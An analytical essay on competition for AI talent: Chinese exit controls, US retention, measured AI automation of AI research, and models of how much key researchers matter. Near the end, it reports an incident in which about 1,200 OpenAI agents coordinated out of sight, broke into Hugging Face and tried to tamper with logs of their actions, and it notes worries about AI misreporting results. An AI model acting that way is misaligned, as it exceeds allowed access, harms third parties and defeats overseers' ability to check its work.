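Exit controls work best against poaching. A researcher who needs permission to leave the country can't simply accept an American job offer, and an employer may not keep a senior position open while a ministry decides.

The family rule makes this even harder. Someone who gets permission to attend a conference is less likely to stay abroad if their spouse and children are still in China, as Shahram Amiri's return to Iran suggests. The rule also weakens Rehman's proposal to offer family reunification to prominent scientists, because a child who can't leave China can't use an American visa.

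A researcher on the list who is determined to leave China would have to do so secretly, which would make an ordinary change of job a defection.

The controls matter less for the other instruments. American visa refusals and China's exit controls both keep Chinese researchers out of the United States. Staying in China protects researchers from arrest abroad, one of the dangers that concerned officials in 2025. It offers little protection against a state willing to kill them, since several of Iran's scientists were killed inside Iran.

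The controls could also hurt China, as Bloomberg warned in May that they might push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Because officials choose whom to restrict by importance, a young engineer can avoid the list by leaving before becoming important. China would then keep its current leading researchers but lose some of their potential successors.

Chinese researchers abroad have a new reason not to return, since someone who takes a senior job at Alibaba might not be allowed to leave again if the job goes badly. The SCCEI figures imply that about 1,750 scientists of Chinese descent moved from the United States to mainland China or Hong Kong in 2021. If exit controls deterred 2 percent of a group that size, China would lose about 35 scientists a year, and the controls would have to stop about 35 equally useful people from leaving to make up for it. Most of the 1,750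 didn't work on AI, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that deterring a small share of potential returnees could cancel out the benefit of the controls.

Damien Ma, who worked on Carnegie's count of researchers, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). It is too early to know whether the controls have changed how many people leave or return.

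Isolation from foreign research could also hurt Chinese labs. Chinese researchers can still read American papers, but those who can't travel miss the conversations in which people mention failed experiments or hint at what their employer is trying next. If Chinese labs are behind, they probably have more to learn from these conversations than to give away. They may still have valuable secrets, particularly about training good models with few chips.

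### Secrets, money or irreplaceable people?

China chooses which researchers to restrict by their importance, which is the main reason to think that officials regard some of them as hard to replace. It has long restricted nuclear scientists in the same way. Officials seem to be worried about particular people rather than a mass exodus, since AI talent migration to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web.

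But a person can be important because of what they know and still be easy to replace. Suppose eleven engineers at a Chinese lab know which mix of training data works best. If an American company hires one of them, it learns the secret, but the Chinese lab still has ten engineers who know it and has lost hardly any labour.

Protecting secrets seems to be a large part of the policy. Employers say they hold passports because staff may have access to state or commercial secrets, The Next Web reports. In a question-and-answer session about the September rules, translated by Webull, officials listed illegal technology transfers abroad among the problems they wanted to solve, along with gambling and phone and online fraud. The consultancy Trivium also saw the rules as a sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of key technology, according to Associated Press' *China to enforce exit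 bans to protect national security* (2026).

The details of the approval system could show whether officials care more about protecting secrets or keeping irreplaceable people. To protect secrets, they would include junior staff with access to them and lift the restrictions once those people's knowledge was out of date. To keep irreplaceable people, they would restrict fewer researchers for much longer and also worry about moves between Chinese companies. Nobody has published the list of restricted researchers or the conditions for getting off it.

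One report suggests that officials also worry about researchers moving between companies within China. Noqta, a minor technology site, writes that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. If true, this is better evidence than any travel restriction that officials value the team itself, because a researcher who joins another Chinese company doesn't take secrets to the United States. However, provincial officials may simply want to keep a famous local company strong, even if that hurts companies in Beijing.

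China may also be restricting travel to keep capital and companies from leaving. Prior quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks the new rules reflect deep concern about a weak economy and capital leaving the country. In late April 2026, Chinese agencies told AI companies including Moonshot and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. The travel list includes founders and executives as well as researchers, and the family rule reportedly covers relatives of some AI and chip executives. A government might want to stop these people from moving their companies abroad even if others could do their technical work.

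China also restricts many people whom it could easily replace. State-owned companies hold the passports of senior executives, and under decrees from April 2026 the government can stop employees of foreign companies from leaving if their employers help enforce sanctions against China, The Jerusalem Post reported. An exit ban puts almost no burden on the government and falls mostly on the researcher and the employer, so officials might use one even if they thought the person's departure would do little damage.

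Heavy spending to avoid losing these researchers' work would be stronger evidence that officials value it. The government could, for example, pay to train a substitute for every researcher on the list, or give the researchers enough money and compute that they had no wish to leave. Even then, officials could be wrong about whom they need. At most, the travel controls suggest that Chinese officials expect the departure of some AI specialists to do more harm than the restrictions do. They don't show how long any resulting delay would be.

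### How the United States keeps its researchers

A country can value its AI researchers highly without strictly controlling their travel. The United States does not restrict its researchers as China does, yet American companies have reportedly offered some of them more than $300 million. The difference in controls has more to do with law and politics. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen considers it unthinkable that Western governments would impose controls like China's. A researcher at a private AI company is normally free to take a better job, even one abroad.

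American law mostly restricts what people do with technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even if it happens inside the United States. The 2022 work ban stops Americans from helping advanced chipmakers in China, but it doesn't stop them from travelling there. People with security clearances face closer scrutiny, but most employees of AI companies don't have clearances.

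Companies can't compel people to stay either. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The companies rely on pay, compute and the chance to work on the best models, but often lose people anyway. Their staff also have less protection from foreign threats than Frazier would like, and Iran's threat against American technology companies in March 2026 made the danger more concrete.

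Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to running Tencent's AI research, contrary to Yen's claim that there have been no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western AI companies to Chinese ones. A travel ban might have kept Yao in California, but if the United States had been known for such bans, he might never have gone there for his doctorate.

Yen suggests milder measures for researchers trained at public expense, such as a waiting period before they join certain employers or a requirement to report later jobs. A one-year waiting period could protect many AI secrets reasonably well, because methods go out of date quickly. It would also lose less goodwill than an exit ban, since researchers could still travel and would know when they could take the job. But the company they left would still lose their work.

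## How much AI research AI now does

How much a company loses when a researcher leaves depends partly on how much of that person's work AI can do. At Anthropic, AI now writes nearly all the code and can run many experiments once a person has set the goal. On small test problems, the best model chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. People still decide which problems to work on. There is very little public evidence about how much AI helps manage large training runs.

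Most figures from inside an AI lab come from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to publish impressive ones because it sells its model, Claude, as a tool for programmers.

### Writing code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share above 80 percent in May 2026. By September it was about 90 percent, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

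Anthropic's engineers are also producing much more code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A few months later it was reporting a 45-fold increase, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). If code measured progress, Anthropic would have become more than five times faster within months, and nothing else suggests that it did.

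METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On software tasks, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour and a half. According to Anthropic, time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was close to the most it could measure without new tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

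A model with a horizon of 16 hours still fails half the time on tasks that long, so it can't be relied on to work unsupervised for two working days. If a project consists of four such tasks and nobody checks the results, the model gets all four right about one time in 16. The model is far more useful to someone who can spot a failure and tell it to try again.

Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. However, when Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Different grading may partly explain the difference in results. Another copy of Claude judged Anthropic's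 sessions and counted as a success any in which Claude clearly did the task without needing correction, whereas Epoch AI compared the models with what it expects of its staff.

### Running experiments

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times as fast.

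Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents a whole research problem, to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

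The agents probably had about ten times as many working hours as the researchers. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. This last limitation is serious for a frontier program because a method that works only on small models won't improve its next release. Still, AI can now do most of the work of running experiments when the goal and the score are clear.

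### Choosing experiments

Research taste is harder to measure, because a good idea can fail if it is coded badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) deals with this by using the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, for every model or person tested. The model or person describes an experiment in words, the agent codes it and runs it on a single chip, and the model or person reads the results and proposes the next experiment.

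The eight tasks include selecting training data and training small language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in choosing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Everyone had up to 40 hours of chip time.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it would typically take about 17 hours to reach a score that an expert needed all 40 hours to reach. With only eight tasks, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

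The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. So most of the recent gain has come from reaching a given result sooner, which helps a lab that is short of compute but may not lead it to better ideas.

TasteVal gives the coding to a fixed agent, so it leaves out what researchers learn by writing and debugging their own code. Noticing a bug like the one in Hugging Face's SmolLM3, for example, would mostly have been the agent's job. To test whether this arrangement holds models back, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 also do the coding, and it did about as well as it had with the fixed agent. But this doesn't show whether the arrangement held back the experts, who are used to reading their own code, more than the models.

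The tasks are also tidier than frontier research, because every participant can get a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores.

The strongest experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation, which matters a lot in expensive research. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Mistaking random variation for an improvement wastes a few hours on one chip, but at a frontier lab it could put a useless change into a training run costing many millions of dollars.

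None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is no evidence that people are more inventive. A 40-chip-hour task may be too short for anyone to invent something.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives everyone the problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one. Choosing problems may be the most valuable part of research taste, and there seems to be no good measure of it.

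Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor decision, asking the models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, scored 51 percent. This shows improvement, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had decided poorly.

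The second test, a benchmark called TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's verdict on which proposal is better 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model Anthropic tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, that small advantage could be luck. The verdicts are based on which proposals experts preferred, and nobody ran the studies to check whether the experts were right.

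Anthropic's hiring suggests that it still needs people for their judgment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise judgment and autonomy over technical expertise. Junior technical positions have also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

### Managing large training runs

The evidence is weakest for the work that OpenAI's 24 "babysitters" did for GPT-4. A benchmark can't easily reproduce that work, because a test on one chip has none of the faults that appear when tens of thousands of chips run together for weeks.

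Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. AI can evidently help diagnose faults, but a company is likely to publish its best examples. This one is also weak evidence of how AI would handle harder decisions, such as whether to stop a run that seems to be going slightly wrong.

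METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic researchers reported "signs of life". It seems safest to treat this work as partly automated, with people still in charge.

### What the 26 percent measures

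Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly publish how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's first figures showed that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been below 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an account of the method by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

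Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a six-level scale designed by Epoch AI. At the "Leading" level, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

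The table shows how strongly AI's share of the work at Anthropic depends on what one counts. The second row covers the whole company, and the last three cover AI research and development.

| What is counted | AI's share |
| --- | --- |
| Code, September 2026 | About 90% |
| Hours worked by interactive agents and employees, August 2026 | About 86% |
| Work in which AI at least collaborates, August 2026 | Over 90% |
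| Work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% |
| Work that Claude does fully autonomously, August 2026 | None |

The 86 percent comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who found that agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the figure isn't AI's share of labour either.

The 26 percent figure doesn't show that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. Suppose a team spends half its time running experiments, and Claude starts to lead them. If the team uses the time it saves to supervise three times as many experiments, Claude leads half of the work, but the team still needs everyone. Wilmers and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to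 read everything their agents produce.

The rapid rise since February may also exaggerate the change. A category counts only once Claude goes from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can make many categories count at once. Claude also did the rating, so any tendency to overestimate its own role would raise the result.

### How much faster research has become

A race between labs depends on how fast their models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

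METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

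METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). If AI accounts for 80 percent of an increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

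In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Quadrupling labour in the labour and compute formula, with *a* at 0.4, makes research about 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's figure partly by luck, since Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated the gain and its models have improved since March. But the calculation shows how researchers can feel four times as productive while their lab's rate of progress less than doubles.

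### Other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs don't seem to have published comparable figures. Jaffe and Sherburn mention that OpenAI has reported that AI does a lot of its research, but without a common scale it's impossible to say whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested three Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5, but left them out of their trend because none was at the frontier when it came out. Their results suggest a rough way to estimate how far behind a Chinese model is. Since December 2025, models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's capabilities index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 6.1 points behind the best model in August, so it should be about 2.5 times less efficient, or four months behind at the recent pace. This assumes that Qwen is as good at choosing experiments as its index score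 implies, which may be wrong if Alibaba trained it mainly to do well on the tests in the index.

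## Whether automation makes key people matter less or more

Each researcher matters less as AI supplies more of the labour, if AI does the same work as researchers. But if AI carries out what a few people decide, losing one of them could matter more, because each directs far more work than before. Published models support both possibilities. I suspect ordinary researchers will soon matter less, while the few who choose what to work on will matter more for a limited time.

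### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a program loses 20 of its 200 equally good researchers. In the first model, people and AI do the same work, so the program's research labour is the sum of the two. When AI supplies 25 percent of the labour, losing a tenth of the people cuts the total by 7.5 percent. When AI supplies 90 percent, the same loss cuts it by 1 percent.

In the second model, AI can do any amount of work, but only after a person has decided what it should do. Human direction then limits how fast the work goes, however much labour AI supplies.

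| | AI supplies 25% of labour | AI supplies 90% of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces people | 7.5% less research labour | 1% less |
| Human direction is the bottleneck | 10% less | 10% less |

If only 20 people set direction instead of all 200, two departures among them cause the 10 percent loss. With *a* at 0.4 in the labour and compute formula, a 10 percent loss of labour delays research by about 15 days a year, and a 1 percent loss by about a day and a half.

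The two models differ even more in how long it takes to replace a researcher. In the first, the program makes up for the loss by running more copies of its AI, which might take a day if it has spare chips. In the second, it has to find someone with equally good judgment.

It isn't clear which row describes Anthropic, where agents work most of the hours but human attention limits how much they can usefully do.

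### When people stop being the bottleneck

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* contains both models and shows when a program moves from one to the other. AI can do a share α of all research tasks. L is human labour, and X is AI labour, measured by how many researchers it is worth. If α is at least X/(L + X), which is AI's share of the labour, research capacity is simply L + X, as in the first model. If α is smaller, people are scarce because only they can do the remaining tasks. Research capacity then can't exceed the following limit, however much AI labour the program has:

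L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which the paper sets at 0.61, measures how easily work on one task can make up for missing work on another. The limit is proportional to L, so losing a tenth of the people lowers the limit by a tenth, as in the second model.

A real program could easily be somewhere in between. If AI supplies 90 percent of the labour but can do only half the tasks, the paper's full formula implies that losing a tenth of the people cuts research capacity by about 8 percent. The loss falls to 3 percent if AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, and to 1 percent if it can do 90 percent or more.

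The paper also estimates how quickly the human-only tasks are disappearing. It combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. With a doubling every 131 days, AI would go from doing half of the tasks to doing 90 percent in about eight months. At the low end of the paper's range, each doubling automates only 30 percent, and the same change would take about 19 months.

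These periods are probably too short for the most important work. METR's tasks have clear goals, and nobody can say how many hours it takes a person to choose a good research direction. The model also treats all human researchers as interchangeable, so it can't show whether a few matter much more than the rest.

### Why a shortage of chips could raise the value of judgment

So far the example has mostly ignored the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own development without more hardware. Whitfill and Wu express the relationship like this:

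F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is now all labour (human and AI), and γ is the weight on compute. This time σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, more labour can keep speeding up research even when compute is fixed. If σ is below 1, Forethought explains that progress hits a ceiling that no number of AI researchers, however smart, can break through. For example, with σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, unlimited labour would make research only 1.7 times as fast.

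Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and about zero, are on opposite sides of 1. They reran both with different data and methods. The estimate near zero stayed close to zero or fell below it, although a negative value makes no sense in the model. The higher estimate ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, with the lowest value coming from a different way of calculating the price of compute. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would mean that labour and compute are slight complements, so even the higher estimate doesn't reliably rule out a ceiling.

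In September 2026, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues called these findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and that the evidence on this is mixed.

If there is a ceiling, AI labour and good judgment have very different values. The next table, another illustration with σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, compares a program that loses a tenth of its labour with one that wastes a tenth of its compute because the people best at choosing its experiments have left.

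| What the program loses | Slowdown before automation | Slowdown after AI makes labour ten times as plentiful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of all labour | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| A tenth of effective compute, through worse choices of experiments | 6.3% | 9.4% |

When AI labour is cheap, extra labour adds almost nothing, but wasted chip time sets a lab back further. So if Anthropic is right that Chinese labs have plenty of researchers and too few chips, losing the few researchers who waste the fewest experiments could still badly hurt those labs.

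There is a plausible counterargument. Some improvements to algorithms only pay off in very large models, so a lab without enough chips can't use them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once the quality of a lab's algorithms exceeds what its training compute can support, better algorithms no longer make its models more capable. The lab could then lose its algorithm researchers and still release equally good models until it got more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the general argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

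### The few people with the best research taste

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, separates coding from taste, which includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The group expects AI to automate coding first, so that a company could replace its entire coding staff, and then to catch up with the best human researchers in taste. In the model's equations, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments.

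Forethought's main approach to AI-driven acceleration starts from how much less compute AI needs each year to reach the same performance, and so how many AI researchers a company can run. The AI Futures Project instead thinks better research taste would drive most of any such acceleration, since more researchers are little use if they are all waiting for chips.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the model.

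| Forecaster | How much better the top researcher's taste is than the median researcher's | How fast AI's taste improves (model's scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | 4 times, up from 3.7 | 2.3, up from 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo | About 4 times | 3 |
| Halstead | 4.35 times | 2.69 |

They roughly agree on how much the best person is worth and disagree more about how soon AI will catch up. Most of these numbers are still judgments, though Lifland raised both of his because of new test results.

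The effect of a fourfold advantage in taste depends on how a company uses its best person. The model averages the taste of everyone whom AI has not yet replaced. If 199 researchers have an average taste of 1.1 and the best has 4, losing the best lowers the company's average by only about 1.3 percent. But if that person chooses the direction for everyone and the successor has a taste of 3, research effort falls by a quarter. Real companies are probably somewhere between these two cases, since leaders choose the main projects but many others choose the experiments.

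In the model, AI replaces the people with the worst taste first. The best few are the last whose judgment still adds anything, and for a while they may direct nearly all of the work. AI's taste has to double twice to get from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If taste as a whole improved at those rates, the best few would matter unusually much for about six months at the recent pace, or 28 months at the older one.

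That estimate is very rough. The best models already beat the experts at choosing experiments, but AI may take much longer to get good at choosing problems, so the period when the best people matter most may not have started.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on how the growth of time horizons changes. One parameter alone could move the date when AI automates coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model avoids this parameter, but it doesn't separate research taste from engineering, so it can't show whether the last people to matter would be a few leaders or a larger group.

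The August update partly addresses METR's criticism by also using estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's central guess is that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. Coding would be fully automated at a speedup of about 20 times, which this trend reaches in spring 2028. The forecasters assume that only technical limits slow AI down, so the real date could easily be later.

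### Why the leader and its rival don't face the same risk

A leading lab can usually replace people with AI sooner, because it has the best models, uses them internally before anyone else can, and has more chips to run them on. According to Lifland and colleagues, the best Chinese models were about four months behind on Epoch's index in August 2026, though the true gap was probably larger, and China had about 12 percent of AI compute.

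Compute could matter more than the four months. Suppose the leader's AI supplies 90 percent of its research labour. A rival with equally good models and as many researchers, but a tenth of the chips to run the models, would get only 47 percent of its labour from AI. Losing a tenth of its researchers would cut the rival's research labour by about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for the leader. In the model where AI replaces people, a state that is ahead therefore has more to gain from targeting researchers than one that is behind.

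The advantage may not last, because a rival can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, or copy a leader's models by training on their output. It then gets AI labour without needing its own best researchers to create it, and it keeps that labour even if it later loses people.

If human direction is the bottleneck, losing key people may hurt the leading program more than it would hurt a follower. A follower can often see what worked for the leader and imitate it, so it needs to make fewer original decisions. It would still need good judgment for problems of its own, such as training a strong model with few chips.

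Automation could also make each month of delay set a program back further. If research became ten times as fast, a one-month delay would leave a program about 12 points behind on Epoch's index instead of 1.2. Twelve points is slightly more than the gap between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the best model in April 2025. Losing a person could therefore matter more even if it caused a shorter delay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

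It is uncertain whether research will speed up that much. Chan and colleagues say past data imply a tenfold speedup within about 18 months of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of its simulations, but warns that this figure isn't a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index made research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

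Training time may also limit the speedup. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the time needed to turn one AI into a better one can't shrink further. Large training runs can take three months or more. When Lifland and colleagues included training time in their forecasts, they predicted somewhat slower acceleration.

### Who can approve, inspect and stop the work

A highly automated lab still needs people who can approve a large training run, control access to the model weights and decide what to do when an AI agent misbehaves. It might have only a few such people, none well known for research.

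Authority is the easiest of these to replace. If a company loses the person who approves training runs, it can appoint someone else the same day. Access is also easy to restore if at least two people have it, though a company that has restricted access to stop spies may have neglected to give it to a second person. Knowledge of how the systems fail is much harder to replace.

Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less AI research could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. They describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately, coordinated on a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Investigating such an incident takes people who know what the agents should have been doing and don't rely on the agents' own account.

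Halstead suspects that unreliable AI, including AI that doesn't report its results honestly, could become the main limit on automated coding. The people who can tell whether the AI's work can be trusted would then be key researchers in the full sense, because nobody could safely use that work without them.

Removing a rival's safety and security staff might not slow its program. A cautious company would stop and wait for replacements, but one that felt it was in a race might carry on with less supervision. The state that removed them would then face a rival that was just as fast and more likely to lose control of its AI. This is a strong reason for a state worried about dangerous AI to leave those staff alone.

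Automation may also leave fewer people ready to take over senior roles. Junior researchers used to learn by writing code and running experiments, which AI now does. If companies hire fewer juniors, as Anthropic has begun to do in technical jobs, senior staff who leave could be harder to replace, even though the companies need fewer people overall.

### What evidence would decide it

Labs could use ordinary absences to test how much key people matter. When a research leader takes several months of parental leave, the lab can check whether the team's agents do less useful work or whether a colleague and the AI manage just as well. A single absence would prove little, but a large lab has many. Parental leave is also better evidence than resignations, since people rarely time a child's birth to fit the state of a project.

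The experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, which would randomly vary the amounts of labour and compute, would be a more direct test. They suggest using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. Human direction is the bottleneck if ten times as many AI agents help a team only when its leader is available, whereas compute is the bottleneck if they help only when the team gets more chips.

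It would also help to know which tasks AI still can't do. Anthropic has rated each category of its research work but published only the totals. Losing a few staff would matter little if most of the human-only work were spread across hundreds of people, but if a dozen people did most of it, the company would be more fragile than its 26 percent figure suggests. No company is likely to publish a list of these tasks, because it would help a rival find the people who do them.

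Spending is a less sensitive clue. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that went to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If a company can keep spending more on AI agents without hiring more people to direct them, AI is probably replacing researchers. If it has to hire more research leaders or pay them much more, those leaders are probably the bottleneck.

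### How long targeting could work

If AI replaces researchers one for one, targeting them becomes less effective as AI does more of the work. For example, a state that could noticeably slow a rival by hiring away 20 researchers when AI does a quarter of the work would need to hire away 150 for the same effect when AI does 90 percent. A rival short of chips would stay vulnerable for longer, but better models would still reduce its need for people.

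If progress is limited by how well people direct the research, targeting them could keep working for as long as they choose better problems than AI does. It might work better for a time, as fewer people direct more of the research. It could then stop working suddenly, once AI chose problems as well as people did. Outsiders would struggle to tell how close a rival was to that point, since the rival would probably use its best models in secret before releasing them.

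Measures that deter future recruits look weak in both models. A student whom the United States discourages from starting a doctorate in 2026 would typically have finished in 2031 or 2032. METR's simpler model projects that AI will be doing nearly all AI research by then.
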